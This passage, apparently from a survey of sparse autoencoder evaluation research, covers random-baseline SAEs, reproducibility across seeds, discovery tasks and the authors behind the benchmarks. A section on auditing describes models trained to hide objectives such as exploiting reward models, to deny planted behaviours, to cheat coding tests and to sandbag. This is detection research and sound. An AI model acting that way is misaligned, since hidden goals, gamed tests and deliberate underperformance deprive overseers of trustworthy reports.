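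Korznikov and colleagues also tried a simpler setting in which every feature was equally common. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that an SAE can decompose such data almost perfectly and that the other two failed because of their designs. Explained variance did not reveal this failure. The ranking of designs may not hold generally. On SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues also found TopK best and Matryoshka worst, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best.

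### Three partly random SAEs

For real activations, the team trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted variants:

- In the Frozen Decoder variant, the latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when each latent should fire.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder variant, each direction starts out random and may move, but its cosine with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder is again free to learn.
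- In the Frozen Encoder variant, the encoder's weights are random, so each latent responds to a random combination of activations. Training sets only its threshold and its direction in the decoder.

The paper's headline is that these variants match fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL, the test that edits one fact and checks that others stay the same. The fuller results are less even. These are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

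| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single variant achieved all the headline scores. The 0.69 for probing comes from the Frozen Decoder, which did badly on RAVEL. The 0.73 for RAVEL and the 0.87 for interpretability come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which scored only 0.66 on probing. The two fully frozen variants reconstructed the activations far worse than the trained SAE did. They did a little better with JumpReLU, scoring about 0.6 compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE.

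Two of the variants have a fully trained encoder, so a good score on sparse probing or automated interpretability, which ignore the decoder, may reflect something the encoder learned. The Frozen Encoder is the stricter null test for these measures, and it did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5. Still, one of its latents could detect a concept with an average accuracy of 0.64, well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues think this is largely because there are so many latents, since some of 73,728 random latents will match almost any concept by luck. Chanin's audit had found the same problem with an SAE whose weights were all random.

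### How random the best variant is

The Soft-Frozen Decoder supplied two of the three headline results, and it is not very random. A direction of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction consists of two perpendicular parts:

direction = 0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (learned part)

The random start has length 0.8 and the learned part, perpendicular to it, has length 0.6, so the combined vector has length 1 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Training sets the direction of the learned part. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random start is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 (one divided by the square root of 2,304). If training points the learned part at the feature, the combined vector's cosine with the feature rises to about 0.6.

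Korznikov and colleagues argue the opposite. They calculate that the chance of a given feature lying close enough to any latent's initial direction for the latent to reach it exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a perfect match, but a cosine similarity of 0.6 is still substantial and may be enough to pass the tests.

They also tightened the limit, which helps to settle the matter. In this table the first row is a Frozen Decoder with directions drawn evenly from all possible ones, as the Soft-Frozen variants' starting directions were. (The Frozen Decoder in the earlier table had random directions with the same overall pattern of variation as real activations, which gave it a better start.)

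| Smallest cosine with the start | Longest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (fully trained) | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The team stresses that probing and RAVEL scores hardly fell when they tightened the limit from 0.80 to 0.95. But the first row shows that adding a learned part with a length of at most 0.31 raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and RAVEL from 0.56 to 0.68. The good RAVEL score therefore seems to depend mostly on what the decoder learned, so it is weak evidence that random directions are as good as trained ones. Probing with one latent did not improve in this way, so the null test casts much more doubt on that measure.

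During ordinary training of one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps, while most directions were still close to where they had started. It was 0.86 at the end. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize from this that SAEs reconstruct well by slightly adjusting random directions, without finding new ones. They do not claim to have confirmed this mechanism.

Another problem with RAVEL is that an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5. At layer 19 of the same model, the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51 and the variants scored 0.49 to 0.51, so they matched only because none of them could edit facts. The results for Llama 3 8B were similar, with the trained SAE scoring 0.53.

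The team trained each SAE three times and found that the trained SAEs did significantly better than the variants in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. The other 19 probing and RAVEL comparisons showed no clear difference, but failing to find one with three runs doesn't show that two SAEs are equal. For the headline RAVEL pair, the trained SAE scored 0.01 lower, and the standard deviations imply a 95% interval from roughly 0.11 worse to 0.09 better.

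"Match" is therefore too strong for the results as a whole, but they support a weaker claim that is enough for a null test. An SAE can get a good interpretability score with directions that stay close to random, and a good single-latent probing score with entirely random directions, so neither score can show that the directions are right.

In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the latest version, they describe their findings more narrowly, as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues also changed their emphasis. They first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the new title is about the metrics, and they say they do not claim that SAEs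 learn nothing extra from trained models.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new SAE design should train the three variants on the same data, test them on the same measures, repeat the training where possible, and report the gap on each measure separately. They found that the TopK design, despite its success on artificial data, did not clearly outperform its frozen variants on Gemma, and they conclude that the success was specific to the simple data. But if the usual measures can't distinguish learned directions from nearly random ones, they might also fail to detect a real advantage of TopK.

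### Whether repeated training finds the same latents

If SAE training finds features that are really in the model, it should find them again from a different random initialization. Reproducibility is therefore another standard for judging SAEs, and testing it requires no labels or list of true features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Because the order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions. They called a latent shared if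 both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the others. Overlap fell with more latents or a higher L0, and rose with longer training. At the same sparsity, TopK SAEs had better reconstruction than ReLU SAEs but overlapped less.

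Many of the latents without a counterpart had poor descriptions, but some were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on the detection test. The nearest latent in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, often in other languages. A latent with a good description may therefore not appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

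If a model has many more features than an SAE has latents, two SAEs could have low overlap even though both found real features. High overlap also does not prove that the latents are right. PCA gives the same directions every time, yet in Huben and colleagues' tests those directions were often much harder to describe than SAE latents.

### The case for measuring consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as an essential standard. Otherwise, people who have spent months labelling one SAE's latents may have to start again with the next, and methods that steer with a latent or delete it depend on something that may be an accident of one run. Song and colleagues propose pairing the latents one to one and averaging how closely their directions agree:

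consistency = (|cos θ₁| + |cos θ₂| + … + |cos θₙ|) / n

Here θ₁ is the angle between the first pair of directions, and n is the number of latents. TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations reached about 0.80, and pairs with more similar directions also tended to have more similar descriptions. The team therefore considers the pessimism about consistency unjustified.

This average is not directly comparable with the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose reported. If 60% of latents had a partner with a cosine similarity of 1 and the rest had one of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would count as shared.

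Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. If a set of directions allows only one way to write each activation with k active latents, and two TopK SAEs both reconstruct enough varied data perfectly, they must have learned the same directions apart from order and scale. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem does not apply directly to them. In an artificial test with 16 features in eight dimensions, the average similarity between learned and true directions was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for a standard ReLU SAE. These scores should be compared with those of random directions, which line up fairly well in such a small space. By a rough calculation, two random sets of 16 would score about 0.6, so the standard SAE may have learned almost nothing. Chance agreement is much lower in the large activation spaces of language models.

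### Which latents fail to reappear

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 to see which latents reappeared across runs. For each latent in one SAE, they measured the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. The average share was about 75%, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every SAE or, less often, in almost none.

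Deleting unstable latents hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, while deleting stable ones did much more damage. This was true even though the team deleted four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable ones firing less than half as often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as capital letters or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

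As a group, however, the unstable latents occupied much the same part of activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise. Suppose a model uses a whole plane of directions. One SAE might describe it with a north–south latent and an east–west latent, and another with two diagonal latents that cover the same plane. Differences between runs may therefore often mean that several descriptions are equally good. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, similarly recommends that researchers report stability across seeds and describe an SAE's latents as one valid approximation instead of the true features.

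Gerasimov and colleagues also collected latents from several runs, removed duplicates, and used the most stable ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had competitive scores on SAEBench. In this experiment at least, latents could be made more reproducible with little loss of performance.

### Training data and reproducibility

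An SAE can also score well on the usual measures long before its latents have settled. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors with SAEs trained on 500 million, keeping the number of training steps the same. One ReLU SAE scored 0.703 on automated interpretability with 5 million vectors and 0.712 with 500 million. Its RAVEL score was higher with the smaller dataset, at 0.657 compared with 0.641. More data raised some other SAEBench scores and lowered others, depending on the SAE's design and the measure.

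The latents themselves changed much more. These are the percentages that met Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent when the team compared each SAE for Gemma 2 2B with the one trained on 500 million vectors:

| Training data | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

These percentages may even overestimate what an independent run would find. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matching latents have the same position number in both SAEs. With thousands of latents in arbitrary order, that would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same random weights. On the other hand, even two SAEs trained on all the data from different seeds would probably share far fewer than 100% of their latents.

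Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a small fraction of the usual data may be enough for someone who only needs good reconstruction. Anyone making a claim about an individual latent should check whether that latent is reproducible, because another SAE with nearly the same benchmark scores may not contain it.

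## Judging SAEs by what they help people discover

In most tests so far, researchers chose a concept in advance, such as harmful intent, and measured how well an SAE could detect or produce it. Someone who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it and train a probe instead. An SAE learns its latents without labels, so it may pick up concepts that nobody has thought to train a probe for. Some researchers therefore think it is fairer to judge SAEs by whether they help people find things that nobody has labelled.

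### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs did badly on the probing and steering tests because the concept was an input, and have done better on tasks where the concept is the output. A familiar concept can still be unknown in this sense. For example, a researcher knows what surprise is but may not know that surprise in a headline predicts how many people click on it.

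One of their examples is a method that Movva helped develop for such questions. Researchers train an SAE on vectors that each summarise a whole headline, pick the latents that predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis about what attracts readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older methods such as topic models, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

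In the other main example, Anthropic researchers used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". By altering the activations, the researchers confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme.

Latents don't need to be as reliable when people use them only for discovery. Once a latent has led a researcher to suspect that surprise attracts clicks, the researcher can label headlines for surprise directly and test the idea without the SAE. Peng and colleagues point out that this test exposes faults in the latent, whereas the same faults would simply cause mistakes if the latent were used as a detector. But the test catches only false leads. If the latent misses so many surprising headlines that it doesn't predict clicks, it won't lead researchers to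 the hypothesis.

### The dispute over the probing results

When Google DeepMind's team deprioritized SAE research, Tom McGrath of Goodfire objected that unsupervised learning was the only way to learn something new. Neel Nanda replied that finding unknown problems was still promising, but that people had originally hoped for more. They had wanted SAEs to divide activations completely into crisp concepts, which Nanda thought should have produced better probes for harmful requests.

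Marks doubted this. He thought the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers work better on unfamiliar data when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that this hypothesis might be false even if SAEs were perfect. He thought it would be fairer to have a person read the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use. Nanda still saw the large gap between the two kinds of probe as evidence against SAEs. He thought most of their best applications were in discovery and leaned towards making discovery the field's central focus, though he saw good arguments on both sides.

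Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated. He thinks most of it lies in overseeing a model's reasoning when no data isolate the unwanted part. For example, a model trained on human approval might give the answer it believes, or the answer it thinks the human believes. If the two answers are the same in every training example, no labels can separate these behaviors, so a probe can't learn the difference. Another commenter doubted that this would happen often if people put as much effort into creating the missing data as into interpretability.

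Another reply compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look but often divide the data in odd ways. Its author accepted that SAEs could suggest hypotheses, but said it was unclear whether they did so better than other techniques, including black-box ones, which need only the text a model produces and avoid the large initial effort of training an SAE. Marks agreed with most of this and said he had long treated SAEs as a rough tool. If this view is right, claims that SAEs help people discover things need to be tested against baselines, as claims about detection do.

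### SHIFT and the biographies

Marks's main example of oversight without isolating data is SHIFT, the technique that SAEBench later automated as SCR. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested it on the biographies of professors and nurses that SAEBench also uses. Their classifier had to learn profession rather than gender without ever seeing a female professor or a male nurse. On the small model Pythia-70M, they proceeded as follows:

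1. They trained a linear classifier on the model's activations for the biased biographies.
2. They estimated how much each latent, in SAEs placed throughout the model, contributed to the classifier's accuracy. This left 67 latents.
3. A person looked at the texts that activated each latent and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Some, for example, promoted language associated with women.
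4. They set those 55 latents to zero. They could then retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies, now without the help of those latents.

Testing every latent in the second step by deleting it would take far too long, so the team used an approximation:

effect of zeroing a latent ≈ slope × (0 − activation)

The slope is how fast the classifier's loss changes as the latent's activation rises. If the activation is 2 and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.3, the slope is −0.3, and zeroing the latent should raise the loss by about 0.6. The loss doesn't follow a straight line, so the team averaged the slope at ten points between the actual activation and zero for greater accuracy.

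SHIFT raised accuracy on balanced data from 62% to 88%. With retraining, it reached 93% and matched a classifier trained on balanced data. On Gemma 2 2B, zeroing latents without retraining reached 76%, compared with 90% for a method that uses no SAE and instead compares each text with a list of concepts. Retraining raised SHIFT's accuracy to 95%, which again matched a classifier trained on balanced data.

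A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, describes a much simpler solution. Its author deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on what was left. These are the results for Pythia-70M, where "worst group" means the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession:

| Method | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
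| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Zeroing random latents | 61.8% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Deleting gendered words | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The deletion result comes from an earlier layer than SHIFT used. At the same layer, deletion reached 86.5%. The post also reports that zeroing just ten latents as tokens enter the model, before it processes them, gave 85.6%. Much of SHIFT's success therefore seems to have come from removing information about particular words. The post concludes that the biographies are too easy a test, not that SHIFT is a bad method.

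Marks said the result made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems, but he stood by the argument for it. Deleting words works only if someone already knows which words carry the unwanted cue, whereas a person using SHIFT can notice the cue while reading the latents. And if the problem is that a model tells people what they want to hear, there may be no words to delete. But if SHIFT worked here mainly as a roundabout way of deleting words, it might fail in the same cases as deletion. The post suggests using SHIFT to improve the deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues as a more convincing test.

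### Finding faults in datasets

SAEs have also helped researchers notice mistakes in their data. In an early version of the test on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team corrected this, and weren't sure they would have noticed it with linear probes alone unless they had read through the data.

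Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in two datasets. In one, made up of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent picked out sentences that people had wrongly labelled as grammatical. In the other, latents showed that AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop and human-written ones with a space. But the team found the same problems without an SAE. They ran an ordinary probe over a large collection of general text and read the passages it scored highest. If nearly all of those passages end with a full stop, the probe has probably learned to detect full stops rather than AI writing.

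The SAE was still considerably easier to use, because Neuronpedia already had descriptions and examples for its latents. The team also suspected that their baseline would miss a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important. They suggested a test in which people have to do a lot of this work in a short time, where SAEs might do better.

### Comparing what models write

An SAE used to study text doesn't have to come from the model that wrote the text. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) fed documents to Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of the 65,536 latents in its SAE fired on each one. To compare two collections, they looked for latents that fired in many more documents of one than of the other. A language model turned the top latents into at most ten hypotheses, and another checked each hypothesis against the texts. Among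 other things, the researchers found that Grok 4 asked about ambiguities in a question more often than nine other leading models did.

One team compared an SAE with language models that read pairs of answers and listed the differences. The SAE found larger differences on average, and the language-model baselines cost two to eight times as much. The SAE's hypotheses also held up more often when the team compared one model with many others, but not when it compared just two models.

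In another test, the team hid ten texts with an unusual combination of properties, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They scored each pair of latents by how much more often the two appeared together than chance would predict:

score = log( p(both) / (p(first) × p(second)) ) / −log p(both)

Here p is the share of documents in which a latent fires. Suppose a Croatian latent fires in 10 of 1,000 documents, and an emoji latent fires in those 10 and 30 others. The score is log(0.01 / (0.01 × 0.04)) / −log 0.01, or 0.70. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that the two always occur together. A pair can therefore score high even if it is rare. The team discarded pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", and recovered the planted combinations. A language model given all the texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

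Two months later, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the baseline for comparing models. In their version, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and a program groups similar differences into hypotheses. Nanda was a co-author of both papers.

Kempf and colleagues also objected to judging a hypothesis by a single difference in frequency, because this mixes up how often it applies with how often it picks the right model. If it applies to a share f of prompts and is right in a share a of those, the difference is

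f × a − f × (1 − a) = f × (2a − 1)

A hypothesis that applies to 5% of prompts and is always right scores 0.05. So does one that applies to every prompt and is right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The team therefore reported f, the share of prompts a hypothesis applies to, separately from a, its accuracy on those prompts. They measured both on prompts they had not used to find the hypotheses.

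On these measures, the two methods were about equal in three comparisons. Both detected that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. The language-model method described this as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method identified the characters used to draw them. Only the SAE method explicitly reported that the preview used more mathematical notation. But it missed that another model, trained on risky financial advice, gave answers averaging 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model.

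Each of the three comparisons was between two models, and Jiang and colleagues had also found similar reliability in such comparisons. Kempf and colleagues did not test comparisons among many models or searches for planted combinations, so the SAE's advantages on those tasks still stand.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Kempf and colleagues' third comparison used a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method found this planted behaviour, which almost never showed in the model's answers. Someone with access to the model's activations might have found it, and this is the kind of discovery that interests safety researchers most.

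Anthropic had tried such a search with human investigators in March 2025. Researchers trained a model to do whatever it predicted would earn a high score from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found the objective, using techniques that included SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

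This shows that access helped, but not how much the SAE helped, since the successful teams also had the training data. Marks, who led the study, later said that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline. He concluded that when baselines match SAEs, the SAEs' success is weaker evidence for them than it had seemed, and fewer tasks need interpretability at all. He thought the second lesson mattered more in this case.

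People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks (2026), replaced human players with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent investigated 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests, and had learned not to admit to it. The agent could always chat with the model, and the team measured how much each additional tool improved its success over 16 runs per model.

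With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside its role as an assistant. The next two best tools were also black-box. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

SAEs did help in one case. With chat alone, the agent discovered a model's bias against regulating AI in only 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it succeeded in 8, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about specific policies. But with each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15.

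SAEs may be more useful than this comparison suggests. The agent saw only the latents for 50 fixed prompts and could not run the SAE on its own questions. The SAE also came from the original Llama model, so it may have lacked latents for what the modified versions had learned. And the agent did not always use the evidence it had. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The SAE showed the agent latents for the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think this gap between having evidence and using it may narrow as agents improve.

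Black-box access isn't always enough either. In another auditing game (Taylor et al., 2025), it was not sufficient to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### What counts as a discovery, and what it costs

Planting a behaviour gives researchers a known answer to score against, but the score then ignores anything else the agent discovers. In AuditBench, the agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses matches the planted behaviour. It gets no credit for finding a worrying behaviour that the original Llama already had. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, because training on a narrow topic leaves clear traces in a model's activations.

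When researchers haven't planted an answer in the data, someone has to judge which findings are true and which are interesting. Truth is easier to judge, provided that the check uses new data. If researchers test 65,536 latents for a link with clicks on headlines and accept anything significant at the 5% level, they can expect about 3,300 false discoveries by chance, but most of these will disappear on a second set of headlines. Whether a finding is interesting is a matter of opinion. Kempf and colleagues averaged ratings from three language models, but noted that even people might disagree. They also acknowledged that their method scores only the differences that someone has found, not those that everyone missed.

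How much an SAE saves depends on what researchers count. In the saving they reported, Jiang and colleagues counted the text that language models had to process, but not the training of the SAE, which Goodfire had already trained and released. Leaving out training is reasonable for someone who can reuse an existing SAE many times, but much less reasonable for a developer who would have to train one for each new model. The reported saving also leaves out people's time. An SAE with 65,536 latents has about two billion pairs of latents, and even after filtering, someone has to read the texts behind the top pairs to see whether the pairs mean anything.

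## Who set the new standards

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model is expensive, so most researchers who test SAEs use ones that somebody else has released. Often they have also worked with the people who released them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-wrote the Gated SAE paper, SAEBench, the study of 113 probing datasets and the post on harmful requests. For five evaluations, this table gives the authors' workplaces, the SAE designs or rival methods that some of them had helped to create, and their outside support:

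| Evaluation | Workplaces | Own designs or methods | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench | Decode Research, University College London, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others | Gated, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, P-annealing and Matryoshka SAEs | MATS, Open Philanthropy, Lambda |
| 113 probing datasets | MIT, Google DeepMind | Gated and JumpReLU SAEs | MATS, US National Science Foundation |
| Harmful requests | Google DeepMind | Gated and JumpReLU SAEs | – |
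| AxBench | Stanford, Pr(AI)²R Group | ReFT-r1 | Open Philanthropy |
| Partly random SAEs | HSE University and other Russian institutes | OrtSAE | None |

### Developers who tested their own work

Seven of the eight people who introduced Gated SAEs (Rajamanoharan et al.) also co-wrote the post by Smith et al. about a year later. They knew the method as well as anyone. When their SAE probes did badly, they trained the SAEs further on real conversations, which few outsiders would have done. They had also spent much of 2024 trying to improve SAEs, so they had little to gain from a negative result.

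Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who both worked on the probing study, had also helped to produce Gemma Scope, the source of the JumpReLU SAEs used in its main experiments. Rajamanoharan had developed the JumpReLU design. Kantamneni and colleagues describe Nanda as the project's main senior author. They credit Engels with the idea for the toolkit test and Kantamneni with running the baselines.

These results are less independent than they look. Smith and colleagues justified their change of direction partly by "parallel external work" on probing, unlearning and steering. Two of them had co-written the probing study, and a third, Arthur Conmy, had co-written the unlearning study. Only the steering study, AxBench, had none of them as an author. Shared authors don't make a result wrong, but they could carry the same mistaken assumption about how to use SAEs into several studies.

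The DeepMind team moved away from SAE research partly because of these results, so its members now have some incentive to show that the move was right.

### The authors of SAEBench

SAEBench has 15 authors, who together had helped create five of the seven designs it compares. Karvonen and Nanda had both worked on Matryoshka SAEs, which did best on five of the eight measures, and they chose those measures with Can Rager and Sam Marks. There is no sign that they tilted the comparison. Karvonen and colleagues trained every design on the same data and reported that Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well. Still, the count of five out of eight depends on the choice of measures, and including more measures of reconstruction would have made Matryoshka SAEs look worse.

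Chanin, who later audited SAEBench, had built its absorption measure with Demian Till, who argued that even a perfect SAE might lose to ordinary probes. As an insider, Chanin knew the code and which results to distrust. Chanin was also willing to criticise colleagues' work, since Karvonen and Rager built SCR and TPP, the two measures that the audit rejects. The audit left out absorption, the measure Chanin had helped to build. The stated reason, that absorption diagnoses only one fault, is sensible, but Matryoshka SAEs have one of their largest leads on that measure. The audit also relied on artificial data that Chanin had helped to design. A check by people with no part in SAEBench would therefore be useful.

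### Stanford and Moscow

Wu and colleagues had no SAE design of their own, but they had a rival method, ReFT-r1, and they chose the concepts, the judge and the scoring rule for the comparison in which it beat SAEs. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution about the size of ReFT-r1's lead. It matters less for the finding that prompting steers better than SAEs, because prompting also beat ReFT-r1.

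The Stanford group had some ties to the others. Four of the AxBench authors had helped create RAVEL, the fact-editing test that SAEBench adopted, and the team thanked Nanda for suggestions on selecting latents. The group may still have had less practice than SAE developers at getting good results from an SAE. Later researchers did get better steering scores, partly by choosing latents differently.

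Korznikov and five colleagues built the partly random SAEs. None of them co-wrote any of the other four evaluations, and they declare no specific funding and no competing interests. However, the same six people had proposed their own SAE design, OrtSAE, in 2025. They left it out of their main experiments, so those don't show whether it would pass the test they applied to other designs.

Their tools were not independent either, since they took most of their measures from SAEBench and trained their SAEs with a code library that Marks and Karvonen had helped write. Using familiar tests made their criticism harder to dismiss. Reusing existing tools also made the work practical, and each SAE took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

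### Training programmes and funders

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues did their study through MATS, a programme that pairs newer researchers with mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley, California, and lets some of them continue for another 6 to 12 months in London. Nanda and Marks supervised SAEBench, which was also a MATS project. SAEBench suits short projects, which need quick experiments. Karvonen and colleagues wanted one script to run all the tests, and they set a limit of one to two hours per SAE. That limit would have excluded any test that needed weeks of human investigation, however informative it was.

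Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, supported both SAEBench, a benchmark for improving SAEs, and AxBench, in which prompting outperformed SAEs. It also funded Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), who argue in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* for replacing SAEs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. This mix of projects gives no reason to think that the funding favoured one view of SAEs.

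### How released SAEs determined the experiments

Gemma Scope directly influenced which models AxBench tested. To save on training costs, Wu and colleagues preferred models that already had SAEs, so they used the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Gemma Scope also has SAEs for the 27B version, but AxBench needed a list of concepts for their latents, and nobody had published one. The team steered the chat version of the 2B model with SAEs for the base version, because none existed for the chat version.

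Much of the evidence comes from two layers, each in a different model. AxBench, the main probing experiments and the test on harmful requests all used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, in its base or chat version. Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of newer designs, SAEBench and the main tests of partly random SAEs all used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. If SAEs work unusually badly at one of these layers, several papers would underrate them. The studies of probing and of partly random SAEs reduce this risk by repeating some tests on Llama models.

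Neuronpedia connects several of these projects. Google DeepMind (2024) thanked Johnny Lin, Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges of Neuronpedia when it released the SAEs, and the three later became joint first authors of SAEBench, along with two others. The site now hosts SAEBench's results. It also supplied the concepts for AxBench, though Wu and colleagues acknowledged that Neuronpedia's automated labels often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor scores. Kantamneni and colleagues chose one SAE for their tests on altered data because Neuronpedia had descriptions of its latents.

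People who release SAEs can also set everyone else's defaults. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes transcoders for only one model, Gemma 2 2B, and found that they damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs did. A year later, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reported no known public transcoders for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Pythia-70M. The paper used Gemma Scope's recommended SAEs, which have an L0 near 100. That is a reasonable default, but Kantamneni and colleagues had found that SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes.

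Gemma Scope 2 may have a similar effect on the next round of tests. It offers the widest choice of sizes at only four layers in each Gemma 3 model. Google DeepMind suggests that most people looking for latents connected to a behaviour use SAEs from those layers with about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60. The release does make one of the newer standards easier to apply. It includes SAEs from several random seeds for some settings, so other researchers can check whether a latent reappears without training their own.

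### What later papers measure

Researchers have adopted the new tests more readily than the new baselines. Besides Korznikov and colleagues, other teams used SAEBench in 2026 to study reproducibility and the amount of training data. Chanin's audit includes a version of sparse probing based on the 113 probing datasets, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses them to study transcoders, including those from Gemma Scope 2.

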